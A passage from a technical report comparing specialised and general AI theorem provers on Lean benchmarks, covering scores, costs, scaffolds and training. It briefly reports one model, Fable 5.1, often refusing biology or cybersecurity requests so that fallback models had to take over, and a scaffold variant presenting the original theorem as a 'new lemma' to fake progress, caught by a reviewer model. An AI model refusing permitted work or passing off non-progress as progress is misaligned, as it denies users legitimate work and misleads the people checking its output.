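Nearly all of these differences favour the specialised provers. A company that runs its prover on its own infrastructure can give it the tools, memory and working time that suit it best, whereas the general models shared one set of tools. The comparison is fair for a customer choosing between finished products, but less fair as a test of whether the underlying models are good at proofs.

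**Helper lemmas.** Because they return a whole file, Aristotle and AlephProver can prove a lemma separately and then use it. In this small example, the lemma is that n + n is always even:

```lean
theorem double (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k := ⟨n, by omega⟩

theorem target (a b : Nat) : ∃ k, (a + a) + (b + b) = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨i, hi⟩ := double a
  obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := double b
  exact ⟨i + j, by omega⟩
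```

A general model can submit only what follows the `:=` of the target theorem, so it has to put the lemma inside the proof:

```lean
by
  have double : ∀ n : Nat, ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k := fun n => ⟨n, by omega⟩
  obtain ⟨i, hi⟩ := double a
  obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := double b
  exact ⟨i + j, by omega⟩
```

The mathematics is the same, and models manage this well. Vals AI reproduces one successful proof, of a theorem about Noetherian schemes, which runs to 141 lines and begins with two general lemmas in this form. The restriction matters more as proofs get longer. A proof body cannot add top-level definitions, and by default Lean limits the work it does on each declaration, so one long proof can time out when the same argument split into separate lemmas would not.

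**Web search.** Aristotle solved all 40 problems on which it did not search the web and 46 of the 60 (77%) on which it did. The gap is more likely to arise because Aristotle searches when it is stuck on a hard problem than because searching hurt its performance.

The effect of the searches is unknown. Without the web, Aristotle would have scored between 40%, if all 46 successes depended on searches, and 86%, if none did. The private Lean statements should not be online, but many of the problems are textbook exercises, and a search could find a solution in English. Harmonic's API has no setting to turn search off, so Vals AI could not test Aristotle without it for comparison. Web access is unlikely to have made Aristotle fail many problems, so it does not explain why the leading general models did better.

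Vals AI checked Aristotle's proofs in Lean 4.28, the version Aristotle uses, so that library changes would not lower its score. A newer Mathlib can also contain useful theorems that the older one lacks, which could have helped Aristotle on a few problems, but nobody has measured the effect.

AlephProver first ran with limits of $75 and 90 minutes per problem, taken from scripts that Logical Intelligence had supplied. The service reported that it had proved all 100 theorems, but one file still contained an incomplete proof, and Vals AI gave AlephProver 99%. Logical Intelligence then said it had intended higher limits and asked for a second run with $500 and 24 hours per problem.

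That run scored 100% because AlephProver solved the one problem it had missed. The proof cost $113 and took 69 minutes, so the first attempt had been stopped by its cost limit rather than its time limit. AlephProver had also failed the problem in all three of Vals AI's retries at the original budget, so the extra point came from the larger budget rather than luck. No other entrant had a second run, and the four general models at 99% might also have solved their last problem with a larger budget.

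Fable 5.1, a general model, often refuses requests related to biology or cybersecurity, so Vals AI set up two Claude Opus models to take over when it refused. This could have favoured Fable 5.1. Vals AI corrected scores on several other benchmarks for this but listed no correction for ProofBench, where such refusals should be rare.

### The problem that only specialised provers had solved

The theorem that cost AlephProver $113 comes from Robin Hartshorne's textbook on algebraic geometry. It concerns affine varieties, which are roughly shapes defined by polynomial equations, and hypersurfaces, which are defined by a single equation. If a hypersurface cuts a variety without containing it, each piece of the intersection has one dimension less than the variety, as when a plane cuts a sphere in a circle.

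Mathlib lacked much of what the proof needed, so Aristotle first wrote about 450 lines of supporting theory. These included a version of Krull's principal ideal theorem, which limits how far one equation can lower the dimension. According to Vals AI's notes, Aristotle solved this problem "and no language model did", while AlephProver solved it on its second run.

Those notes accompany a table in which three language models have solved all 100 problems, including this one, so the remark must predate their results. It was presumably true of earlier models, and would then have been a good example of what a specialised prover could add, but it no longer is. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had to fit the whole argument into one proof body, using the older Mathlib. At their average costs, Sonnet's full run cost about $56 and Opus's about $96, so each proved all 100 theorems for less than AlephProver spent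 on this one.

### Models that don't submit

Low scores near the bottom of the leaderboard may be a poor measure of mathematical ability. Vals AI grades a proof only if the model calls the submission tool, and many models use up their 40 turns without doing so. The harness shows a turn counter, gives increasingly urgent warnings during the last ten turns, and offers only the submission tool on the final turn.

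According to Vals AI, DeepSeek V4 proves nearly everything it submits, but it scored 16%, so it can't have submitted many more than 16 proofs. Another model, Inkling, which also rarely submits, scored zero. Vals AI describes both as unable to stop working rather than unable to do mathematics.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. A model can test its proof in Lean before submitting it, so a model that submits only proofs that compile will be right almost every time, however few theorems it can prove. DeepSeek V4's score doesn't show whether it had good proofs that it never submitted or had none to submit. Three related DeepSeek models scored between 50% and 56%, which could reflect better mathematics, a greater readiness to submit, or both.

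A proof that never arrives is a failure to a customer whatever the reason, but a comparison of mathematical ability should report the submission rate next to the score. The harness could also save each complete proof that compiles during the session and grade the last one if the model submits nothing. AlephProver and Aristotle were less exposed to the risk of not submitting a finished proof because they return a file from their own systems and don't use Vals AI's submission tool.

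### How quickly the general models improved

General models did much worse on this test in March 2026, when Ravi and colleagues published FormalProofBench. ProofBench continues that benchmark. Its page gives the paper as its citation, the two share several contributors, and both use 40 turns, the same three tools and Lean 4.25.2. The paper tested models on 200 private problems. ProofBench now has 100 public and 100 private problems, presumably the same 200.

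Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score in the paper, 33.5%, at $1.34 and about 67 minutes per problem. Gemini 3 Pro followed with 18.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 18.0%. Sonnet 4.5 averaged more than three hours per problem, including retries. Its successor, Sonnet 5.5, takes less than six minutes, costs a third less and solves every problem.

Some of the models' difficulties in March were with Lean more than with mathematics. One problem in the paper concerns separated schemes, the algebraic geometry counterpart of spaces in which different points can be kept apart. Opus 4.5 had the right plan but failed because Lean could not automatically infer that certain objects had the required properties. GPT-5.2 supplied those facts explicitly and succeeded, although its overall score was only 13.5%.

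The best models also seem to work differently now. In March, models that ran more code tended to score higher, and weaker ones often searched repeatedly for lemmas that did not exist. In the later results, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 made far fewer tool calls than most other models on the leaderboard. They typically looked up a specific lemma, confirmed it in Lean and submitted. The balance between searching and running code no longer predicted the score.

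The increase from 33.5% to 100% somewhat overstates the improvement, because the benchmark also changed. In June, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported that the model ranked first on ProofBench with 77%. The same model scores 95% on version 1.1. Vals AI warns that scores from different versions are not comparable but does not explain this increase. Its decision to accept proofs that use `native_decide` changed no model's score by more than one point. Stronger reminders to submit, or corrections to the problems, could explain some of the remaining increase.

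Scores within version 1.1 avoid this difficulty. A Gemini 3.1 Pro preview from February 2026 scores 26%, Fable 5 from June scores 95%, and Fable 5.1 from September scores 100%. The Gemini preview may not have been the best prover available in February, but the gap is so large that general models almost certainly improved greatly within a few months.

The March paper included no specialised provers, so it can't show how far ahead they were at the time. *Formal-AVS*, a smaller benchmark, gives some idea of such a lead. It has 60 Lean theorems about confidence sequences, statistical estimates that remain valid however often an experimenter looks at the data. Aristotle proved 53 of them, and the best general model proved 22 in a single attempt. When a general model could revise its proof over four rounds, it also solved one of the harder theorems, which combine several functions and which no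 general model had proved in a single attempt. So the gap between 53 and 22 reflects differences in feedback as well as in ability.

### The 2025 Putnam problems

By January 2026, a general model with enough tools and money had matched a specialised prover on problems that were new to both. The Putnam competition of December 6, 2025 had 12 problems, A1 to A6 and B1 to B6. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company received them from an official proctor as each half of the exam began. Its specialised system, AxiomProver, solved eight before the exam ended and the other four over the following days.

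Liu and colleagues later solved all 12 problems with Numina-Lean-Agent, which is Claude Code with extra tools. They used Claude Opus 4.5 and no web search. ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 and Aristotle solved 10. The times and proof lengths below cover only the ten problems that all four systems solved, and are sums of the figures Liu and colleagues give for each problem.

| | AxiomProver | Numina-Lean-Agent | Seed-Prover 1.5 | Aristotle |
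|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | Specialised | General | Specialised | Specialised |
| Solved, of 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Unsolved | None | None | A5 | A5, B4 |
| Total time on the shared ten | 32 hours | 26 hours | 34 hours | 20 hours |
| Total length of those proofs | 7,395 lines | 6,687 lines | 12,142 lines | 1,729 lines |

On the shared problems, Aristotle solved the fewest but was the fastest, and its proofs were about a quarter as long as those of its nearest rival. Liu and colleagues attribute the short proofs to the way Aristotle works step by step through proof states. Short proofs are easier to maintain, an advantage that a count of solved problems doesn't reflect. The times are less informative, because Numina-Lean-Agent did everything in sequence and the other systems may have run many processes at once.

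Dollar costs are available only for Numina-Lean-Agent, which had a total budget of about $1,800, including $1,000 for A5 and $300 for B6. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* instead reports token counts, such as 7 million for A1 and 6 million for A2, which can't be converted into dollars without knowing the models and their prices.

Problem A5 took the most effort. The task is to find which pattern of rises and falls occurs most often among all arrangements of the numbers from 1 to n. The answer is the pattern that alternates between rises and falls. Axiom's mathematicians and AxiomProver found the same natural argument, which takes a couple of paragraphs in English. The Lean version took AxiomProver 518 minutes and runs to 2,054 lines, because it must spell out every special case.

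Numina-Lean-Agent needed 34 hours and some human help to solve A5. In earlier experiments it had repeatedly got stuck on one lemma. The researchers suspected that its context had become too long, so they gave the lemma to a subagent that worked on nothing else. The perfect score therefore includes an adjustment they made after seeing where the agent failed. The two perfect scores may also be for different Lean statements of the problems. Liu and colleagues used the versions that ByteDance had prepared for Seed-Prover 1.5, while Axiom started from the exam as the proctor handed it out.

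A difference of one or two problems out of 12 is too small to rank the four systems. In the March results on FormalProofBench, Opus 4.5 solved a third of the graduate-level problems in a simple harness, at $1.34 per problem. Numina-Lean-Agent used the same model with many more tools and about $150 per problem, and solved the whole Putnam exam. The two sets contain different kinds of problems, so the gap doesn't measure how much the tools or the money helped. But general models didn't catch up with specialised provers all at once. A well-funded agent could match them on competition problems months before a general model in a simple harness could match them on ProofBench.

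### What a perfect score can hide

Sonnet 5.5 tied with AlephProver on ProofBench, proving all the same theorems under stricter conditions, so someone who needs proofs of textbook theorems at this level has little reason to pay more for AlephProver. The tie also confirms that all 100 private statements are provable.

The tie is weak evidence that the systems are equally good at proving theorems, because no problem was hard enough to separate them. A small advantage and a very large one would produce the same result. Such a benchmark is saturated, and new models can improve only their cost and speed on it.

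PutnamBench is now saturated too. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that AlephProver had solved all 672 problems by August 25, 2026, at an average cost of $73.98 per problem and a maximum of $1,468.74. Its average cost on ProofBench was about an eighth of that, which suggests that theorems from graduate courses can be easier for it than undergraduate competition problems.

Another agent, from NearAI, has also solved all 672 and published the time and tokens it used on each attempt. *LEVER* (2026), which compares methods of proof search, ranks the problems by how many dollars' worth of tokens the agent's cheapest successful attempt used:

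| Problems, most expensive first | Median time, all attempts |
|---|---|
| 1–50 | 9.6 hours |
| 51–150 | 1.5 hours |
| 151–672 | 0.3 hours |

One problem took five and a half days. A score of 672 out of 672 doesn't show how much solving times vary, but recording those times can make a saturated benchmark useful again. *LEVER* tests its methods on problems 51 to 150, which are hard enough to show differences between methods and practical to run repeatedly. However, this selection reflects what one agent found difficult, and another system might struggle with different problems.

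Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* (2026), an earlier version of the company's product page, lists May 2026 results on a harder test of 41 theorems from recent research papers. AlephProver proved 14, while Aristotle, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 proved seven each. The company says the benchmark's makers confirmed the figures. AlephProver therefore had a clear lead over the general models of the time, but all the general models that score 99% or more on ProofBench came out after that comparison.

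## How much is owed to the model, the scaffold and special training?

When a new prover beats an older one, it usually has a newer language model, better tools and a larger budget, so the higher score doesn't show which of them helped. Numina-Lean-Agent, for example, solved all 12 of the 2025 Putnam problems with Claude Opus 4.5 as its main model, but its tools also call Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Without the informal prover, it solved only four, according to figures in *h1*.

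Researchers can measure the model's contribution by swapping models while keeping the scaffold and budget fixed. They can measure the scaffold's contribution by keeping the model and either removing one part of the scaffold or using a different one. Measuring the effect of special training requires comparing a model with and without that training, in the same scaffold and on the same budget. Few experiments make any of these comparisons cleanly, because budgets are hard to equalise. The effects also interact, since a scaffold that helps one model can limit another.

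### AxProverBase, part by part

Requena and colleagues designed AxProverBase so that they could add or replace each part separately. It works in rounds:

1. A language model, the proposer, receives the theorem, the file around it and notes from earlier rounds. It may send one batch of searches to Mathlib and the web, and then writes a complete proof.
2. Lean compiles the proof. If it fails, the proposer will see the errors. If it contains `sorry`, the proposer will see the goal still open at each one, so it can build a proof gradually.
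3. A second language model, the reviewer, reads any proof that compiles without `sorry` and looks for a changed statement or a trick.
4. After a failure, the model updates a short set of notes, like a lab notebook, and the next round begins. A run has at most 50 rounds.

In their main experiment, Requena and colleagues used 100 random PutnamBench problems, starting with Opus 4.5 alone and adding the parts one at a time. They plotted the results against the number of proofs written, so the graph compares, for example, 20 independent proofs with 20 rounds of revision.

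Revision gave the largest gain, even when the model saw only its previous attempt and Lean's reply, though the model repeated older mistakes. Memory gave the second-largest gain. Requena and colleagues tried two kinds, a full record of the last five attempts and the self-managed notes. With the notes, the model proved 7% more theorems on average, at a 20% lower total cost and with half the variation between runs. Search gave the third-largest gain.

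A simple calculation shows why revision can be so much better than repetition. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. A fresh attempt succeeds only if all 20 are right, which has a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. Fifty fresh attempts have about a 44% chance of including a success. If the model can keep the correct steps and retry only the others, the chance of a complete proof after r rounds is

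(1 − 0.2ʳ)²⁰

This is about 85% after three rounds and 97% after four. Repairs to real proofs are less predictable, because fixing one step can break another and a bad plan may not be fixable. But revision should help most on long proofs, where a fresh attempt almost always has a mistake.

Requena and colleagues then kept the scaffold and swapped the model. On their own, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, all from late 2025, each solved about 5% of the problems in 20 attempts, but in the scaffold the Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as the Gemini models.

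Much of the difference came from the import lines at the top of the file. A Lean file begins by importing the parts of the library it needs, and the names of those parts change. For instance, `Mathlib.Data.Nat.Prime` has become a folder of smaller files. If a file imports a name that no longer exists, Lean stops without checking the proof. Bad imports caused 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's errors and 33% of Gemini 3 Pro's, compared with 1.1% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.4% for Opus 4.5. The Gemini models kept using old or invented names even though the prompt gave the library version.

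More thinking also helped some models. Raising Opus 4.5's reasoning limit from 10,000 to 32,000 tokens per call helped as much as doubling the number of rounds, and at a lower cost. Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving at 10,000 tokens, and Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well on its low and high settings.

The largest reported effect of the scaffold is on LeanCat, the category theory benchmark. Opus 4.5 solved 8.25% of its problems in one attempt and 12% in four, while AxProverBase with the same model solved 59%. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the scaffold's design from the effect of extra work, because one run of AxProverBase can include 50 proofs and nobody reported how many problems Opus 4.5 solves alone in 50 attempts.

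The effect of web search is also unclear, because Requena and colleagues added it in the same step as library search. They allowed it because they think the main difficulty is writing Lean that compiles, rather than finding the argument. This is reasonable for a practical tool, but some of the gain from "search" may have come from reading solutions online. Search gave the smallest of the three gains, so this uncertainty doesn't affect the order of the other two.

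### The same model in another loop

Researchers at Meta later compared AxProverBase with their own scaffold, h1, on the same 100 problems. With Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of $20 per problem, AxProverBase solved 18 and h1 solved 69, including all 18 that AxProverBase solved. Gemini's poor results in the earlier study were therefore partly due to the scaffold.

In h1, the model edits one file over many turns, and Lean checks it after every edit. The model can search Mathlib, look up definitions and test fragments of code at any point. When it submits the file or reaches its turn limit, SafeVerify checks the proof. If the proof fails, a language model summarises what happened and the work continues from the current file. The loop includes no instruction to plan or to split the theorem into lemmas.

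The file in h1 already imports all of Mathlib, and the scaffold undoes any edit that adds an invalid import, so the errors that held Gemini back cannot occur. On one Putnam problem from 1972, AxProverBase spent $20 on 287 builds, of which 175 failed because of bad imports and 84 because of syntax errors. With the same model, h1 solved the problem for $0.15, using 20 small edits and three tests.

AxProverBase also rewrites the whole proof in every round, while h1 changes a few lines. With Gemini 3 Flash, AxProverBase averaged about 6 million output tokens per problem and h1 about 0.6 million. The model in h1 read far more text, but 79% of it came from the cache, which is billed at a low price. As a result, h1 cost $9.00 per problem and AxProverBase $17.39. The experiment does not show how much of the 51-problem gap came from imports, edits or tools.

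Changing the scaffold even reversed the order of the models. In AxProverBase, Opus 4.5 was far ahead of Gemini 3 Flash. In h1, with the same $20 limit, Opus 4.5 solved 61 of 100 problems and Gemini 3 Flash solved 69. That lead is small, and Gemini 3 Flash's output tokens cost about an eighth as much as Opus 4.5's, so the same budget buys many more of them. The result therefore doesn't show that Gemini 3 Flash is better at proving theorems, but it does show that a ranking of models in one scaffold may not hold in another.

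Tools mattered more in h1 than search did in AxProverBase. Without search, scratch code or queries about open goals, Gemini 3 Flash solved 49 of the 100 problems instead of 69. On FATE-X, the hardest level of the algebra benchmark FATE, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 49 of 100 instead of 63. Adding back any one search tool, or the ability to run scratch code, recovered most of the loss. The effect was probably larger in h1 because a model there can search, read the result and search again, whereas AxProverBase allows one batch of searches before each proof. The order of gains in AxProverBase may therefore not hold for other provers.

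Claude Code provides another same-model comparison, this time with Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model:

| Scaffold for Opus 4.8 | PutnamBench sample (100) | FATE-X (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with its usual tools | 81 | 63 |
| Claude Code with h1's prompt and Lean tools | 95 | 73 |
| h1 | 99 | 83 |

Many of Claude Code's failures came from stopping too early. On 30 problems that h1 solved, Claude Code with its usual tools stopped normally without a valid proof, and in 28 cases it left a file that SafeVerify rejected. The Lean tools let the agent see such a rejection before it finished, which was enough for it to solve 20 of the 30. h1 also prevents the model from deciding to stop, and gives it a summary and another round after a rejection. On one FATE-X problem, Claude Code with the Lean tools submitted the same unchanged file 170 times, while h1 made an edit after each of 17 failures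 and succeeded.

Resetting the model's context too often or too rarely also reduces the number of problems it solves. Gemini 3 Flash solved 50 of the 100 Putnam problems when h1 summarised after every turn, 72 when it summarised after ten turns, and 60 after 200 turns. Frequent resets discard text that the model could have reread cheaply. Very long contexts are also cheap, but the model works less well in them.

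### Do elaborate workflows help?

Some scaffolds do prescribe how to find a proof. One is LEAP (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026), which uses only a general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro from February 2026. LEAP first writes an informal proof of the theorem, translates it into Lean and uses the compiler's errors to correct the translation. If this fails, it drafts a plan and turns it into a Lean sketch that proves the theorem from several new lemmas. It then tries to prove each lemma in the same way.

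LEAP keeps all of this in a graph. A goal can have several alternative sketches. Only one has to work, but every lemma in it needs a proof. Branches that need the same lemma share one entry, so LEAP has to prove it only once.

Kung and colleagues tested LEAP on 60 new Lean versions of olympiad-style problems, half of them basic and half advanced. They report that LEAP raised the solve rate of general models from under 10% to 70%. Their detailed results put Gemini 3.1 Pro alone at seven of 60, or 12%, when it had 128 attempts at each problem. A single attempt succeeded about 2.4% of the time. The results also include other scaffolds with the same model:

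| Set-up with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Runs per problem | Basic (30) | Advanced (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, no feedback | 128 | 6 | 1 |
| Hilbert, with Goedel-Prover-V2 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 2 | 13 | 7 |
| LEAP | 2 | 25 | 17 |

The model is the same in every row, so the differences come from the scaffold, the budget and, in Hilbert's case, the specialised prover. The table can't show how much each contributes, because a run of LEAP may call the model many more times than a run of another system.

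A better-controlled test removed the shared graph but kept the rest of LEAP. Without sharing, each branch had to prove its own lemmas, and the total fell from 42 problems to 34. The difference is significant on the paired test. The full version solved every algebra, number theory and basic combinatorics problem, and the reduced version solved no geometry. The reduced version could therefore have solved at most two problems that the full version missed, both in advanced combinatorics.

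LEAP also has a reviewer model, which rejects plans that make no progress. Lean cannot reject them, because deriving a theorem from a lemma that restates it is valid. On Putnam problem A5, a version without the reviewer unfolded the definitions in a theorem, folded them back, and presented the original statement as a new lemma. It failed in all eight attempts, while the full system succeeded within two. This is good evidence about one problem, but Kung and colleagues did not repeat the test on others.

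How much a workflow appears to help depends on the baseline. A model that writes one proof without feedback is a weak baseline. With up to 20 rounds of compiler feedback and nothing else, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 of the 30 basic problems, up from six. Nobody has published a test of h1 on this benchmark, so a longer-running simple loop might close more of the gap to LEAP, which solved 25.

On PutnamBench, Goedel-Architect's planning looked essential mainly because the baseline was weak. Goedel-Architect plans a network of lemmas and assigns agents to prove them. It was compared with a simple tool-using baseline that solved 54.5% of a 200-problem sample in 32 attempts. With the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash from April 2026, h1 solved 598 problems, or 89.0% of the full benchmark, in one run at an estimated $1.08 each. Goedel-Architect solved 597 at $1.47 each, with four runs and informal proofs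 to start from.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports the most expensive test of a workflow, which ran a system called AlphaProof Nexus on 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. The full agent resolved nine, at a few hundred dollars each. It runs ten copies of a prover based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which share a database of partial proofs. A cheaper model compares these proofs and rates them the way chess players are rated, and the provers mostly build on the promising ones. The provers can also send a subgoal to AlphaProof.

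The researchers then tried a basic agent on the same nine problems, with the same model and compiler feedback but no database, ratings or AlphaProof. It solved all nine. On the six problems with detailed published cost curves, the basic agent cost two to five times as much as the full agent for two of the hardest, numbers 125 and 138, but only about half as much for the other four. These figures exclude AlphaProof's computing, which cost about $60 per problem.

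This comparison favours the full agent in one respect, because it covers only the nine problems that agent had solved. The basic agent was not run on the other 344. A fair count would require running both on all 353, or on a sample chosen in advance. But the comparison also favours the basic agent, which had 100 attempts at each problem after the researchers knew that a proof existed. Its nine successes show that a simple loop can find these proofs, but not that it would have found nine on a similar budget.

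The Meta researchers repeated the test on the six problems with cost curves, again with Gemini 3.1 Pro. On five of them, a single attempt by h1 succeeded 82.5% of the time, and a successful search cost $121 on average. The full AlphaProof Nexus agent succeeded 76% of the time, and its successful searches cost $317 on average. These averages leave out the cost of failed searches, which Tsoukalas and colleagues did not publish. On the remaining problem, 125, the full agent succeeded in half its attempts, while h1 failed in all 16 of its attempts because Lean repeatedly timed out. LEAP, with the same model and no web search, solved all nine problems.

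Workflows may still help on the hardest problems, but very few cases support this. Across 707 problems in the same-model comparisons, *h1* lists only two that a specialised workflow solved and h1 did not. One is Erdős problem 125. The other is a group theory theorem that the MerLean workflow proved with Claude Opus 4.7 in just over three hours. h1 failed to prove it in eleven attempts with the same model, which cost $6,000 in total.

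### Swapping only the model

A better model often improves results more than a better workflow does. On FormalQualBench, a set of 23 theorems at the level of PhD qualifying exams, MerLean solved 10 and h1 solved 9 when both used Opus 4.7. With that model's successor, Opus 4.8, h1 solved 13. With GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, it solved 14, including the group theory theorem. The set is small, but h1 with the newer models also cost less per solved theorem, averaging $49 with Opus 4.8 and $26 with GPT-5.6 Sol, against $118 for MerLean.

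The same progress appears on FATE-X within one scaffold. In h1, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 81 of the 100 problems at $113 per problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 at $38. The basic agent in AlphaProof Nexus also depended heavily on its model. It solved all nine Erdős problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro and none with the smaller Gemini 3.0 Flash or 3.1 Flash-Lite.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested five models on 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. An early version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four resolved none. This shows that the newest model could resolve some open problems, but a difference of two could easily be luck, so it doesn't show how far ahead that model was.

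Liu and colleagues expected Numina-Lean-Agent to benefit from newer models, but Kung and colleagues' results suggest that changing the model doesn't always help. With Claude Opus 4.5 as its main model and Gemini 3.1 Pro as an informal discussion partner, Numina-Lean-Agent solved 36 of the 60 olympiad-style problems. With Gemini 3.1 Pro in both roles, it solved 20. LEAP solved 42 with Gemini, so the drop can't be because Gemini was unable to solve the problems. It is more probably because a scaffold built around Claude Code suits Claude, or because two different models catch more of each other's mistakes than one model working with itself.

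Developers who want to benefit from new models therefore need to retest the scaffold with each one. Parts that compensate for an old model's weaknesses can become useless or hinder a new model. Tsoukalas and colleagues chose their complex agent because simple loops had done poorly on competition problems when they planned the project. By the time they compared the two, the models had improved and the simple loop worked.

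### What special training adds

In late 2025, the best specialised system still led the best simple agent on hard algebra. Requena and colleagues collected these results, with Opus 4.5 as the model in AxProverBase:

| System | FATE-M | FATE-H | FATE-X | LeanCat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover | 36.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 48.7% | 2.0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 62.7% | 3.0% | 0% | 9.0% |
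| Seed-Prover 1.5 | Not reported | 80% | 33% | Not reported |
| AxProverBase | 98% | 66% | 24% | 59% |

The three whole-proof models at the top had 64 attempts per problem on FATE and 32 on LeanCat, while AxProverBase had one run of up to 50 rounds. The whole-proof models did fairly well on FATE-M, the easiest level, but solved almost no problems at the harder levels. This could be due to their training on competition problems, their lack of feedback from Lean, or both.

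Seed-Prover 1.5, which combines special training with an elaborate scaffold, beat AxProverBase by 14 points on FATE-H and nine on FATE-X, the two harder levels of FATE. The FATE-H gap is probably real, but the FATE-X gap could be chance. Seed-Prover 1.5 also had a different scaffold and a much larger budget, so the result doesn't show that its training caused the lead. General models have since passed both systems. Opus 4.8 solved 63% of FATE-X in Claude Code with no special Lean tools.

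Training that ignores feedback may prepare a model poorly for a modern scaffold. Kung and colleagues ran Goedel-Prover-V2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same loop, with one attempt and up to 20 revisions per problem, on the 30 basic olympiad-style problems. Gemini solved 11 in the loop and six with 128 independent attempts per problem. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved two in the loop and three with 128 independent attempts. Kung and colleagues conclude that Goedel-Prover-V2 did not benefit from feedback, but the loop allowed only about a sixth as many proofs, and the model might have solved fewer than two problems with 21 independent attempts at each. It is safer to conclude that Gemini gained much more from the loop than Goedel-Prover-V2 did.

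*OProver* tries to solve this by training the model in the same loop of retrieved proofs, compiler errors and revision that it will later use. The developers first trained a general model on 65 billion tokens of Lean, code and mathematics. They then repeated a cycle of running the prover on theorems, training it on its successful repairs, and applying reinforcement learning on theorems it solved only some of the time. They added new proofs to the library for the prover to retrieve in the next cycle.

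Testing the prover after each cycle gives a fairly direct measure of what this training adds:

| Share of miniF2F solved, 32 runs per problem | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| After the first training on text | 79.5% | 84.7% |
| After cycle 1 | 86.2% | 88.1% |
| After cycle 2 | 87.0% | 93.3% |
| After cycle 3 | 91.8% | No third cycle |

The library also grew, so not all of the gain came from changes to the model. The first training already included a great deal of Lean, so the starting point is not a general model untrained in Lean.

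The paper's ablation suggests that feedback matters more than the library. On PutnamBench, the larger model solved 11.3% of problems with both, 7.0% without feedback, and 5.9% with neither. But removing feedback also reduced the number of proof attempts. The 7.0% result used 32 attempts per problem, while a separate test reached 11.3% with 32 runs of up to eight rounds each, or up to 256 attempts.

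That separate test fixes the total number of proofs and varies how OProver divides them between new attempts and revisions. With only eight proofs per problem and the best division, the larger model solved 6.4% of PutnamBench, close to the 7.0% it solved with 32 proofs and no revision. Results on the other benchmarks are similar, so feedback helps roughly as much as generating four times as many proofs. More rounds of revision don't always help, however. With 256 proofs per problem, 32 runs of eight rounds solved 11.3% of PutnamBench, slightly more than the 10.7% solved by 16 runs of 16 rounds.

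The OProver paper calls its analysis budget-controlled, but it controls only OProver's budget, and the rival systems ran under their own rules. Goedel-Prover-V2, for example, scored 8.6% with 32 runs and at most two corrections per run, or at most 96 proofs in total. OProver's 2.7-point lead may therefore be partly due to its larger budget.

A fairer comparison with a model that lacks special training uses OProver without feedback or a library. With 32 proofs per problem, it solved 5.9% of PutnamBench, and the general model DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 5.8%. On miniF2F, OProver solved 87.9% and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 77.9%. Special training thus let a model with 32 billion parameters match or beat a general one with 671 billion, which matters to anyone who has to run a prover on their own hardware.

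Special training did not bring small provers close to the best agents. OProver scored 11.3% on PutnamBench, while AxProverBase scored 54.7% with Opus 4.5, an older model, and h1 scored 89.0% with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

The best evidence that special training saves money comes from Leanstral 1.5, a specialised model from the French company Mistral. The Meta researchers ran it and two Gemini models on the 100 Putnam problems, using the same scaffold, h1, and compared them across the whole range of budgets. Leanstral was the cheapest of the three for any target up to 72 solved problems. Beyond that, only Gemini 3.1 Pro kept improving economically, and it reached 99.

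Leanstral's costs are estimates based on the price of a similar Mistral model, which is $0.60 per million output tokens, compared with $12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Part of Leanstral's cost advantage therefore comes from its small size rather than its training in Lean. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has no special training in Lean and costs even less per token, would have been a stronger baseline. It solved 43 FATE-X problems in h1, with the summaries between rounds switched off by mistake, while Leanstral's developers report 34 in their own set-up.

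## What happens on research theorems and inside real formal libraries?

Putnam problems use concepts that Mathlib already defines, and each problem stands alone. A research theorem or a gap in a working library often requires more. The prover may have to define missing concepts, prove basic facts about them, and fit its code to files that other people wrote. Here is a toy version of a gap in such a project:

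```lean
structure Tame (f : Nat → Nat) : Prop where
  mono : ∀ a b, a ≤ b → f a ≤ f b
  zero : f 0 = 0

theorem tame_double (f : Nat → Nat) (hf : Tame f) :
    Tame (fun n => 2 * f n) := by
  sorry
```

The project's authors invented the term `Tame` for functions that never decrease and that send zero to zero. Mathlib has no theorems about it, so searching the library for a ready-made answer is useless. The prover has to read the definition and supply both parts:

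```lean
  exact ⟨fun a b h => Nat.mul_le_mul_left 2 (hf.mono a b h), by simp [hf.zero]⟩
```

In a real project, such definitions can depend on others in many files, and the proof of one theorem can be thousands of lines long. Several benchmarks from 2026 test provers on this kind of work. General models do well on them, but the strongest specialised provers appear only on a public leaderboard where conditions differ between entrants.

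### Hard theorems on an open leaderboard

That leaderboard is lean-eval, which Lean's developers launched in 2026. Its problems are hard theorems that can be stated in Lean with existing definitions and at most about a page of extra set-up. Most have a published proof in ordinary mathematical language. Anyone can submit a solution, and under the rules in *Lean Eval*, the result depends only on whether Comparator accepts it.

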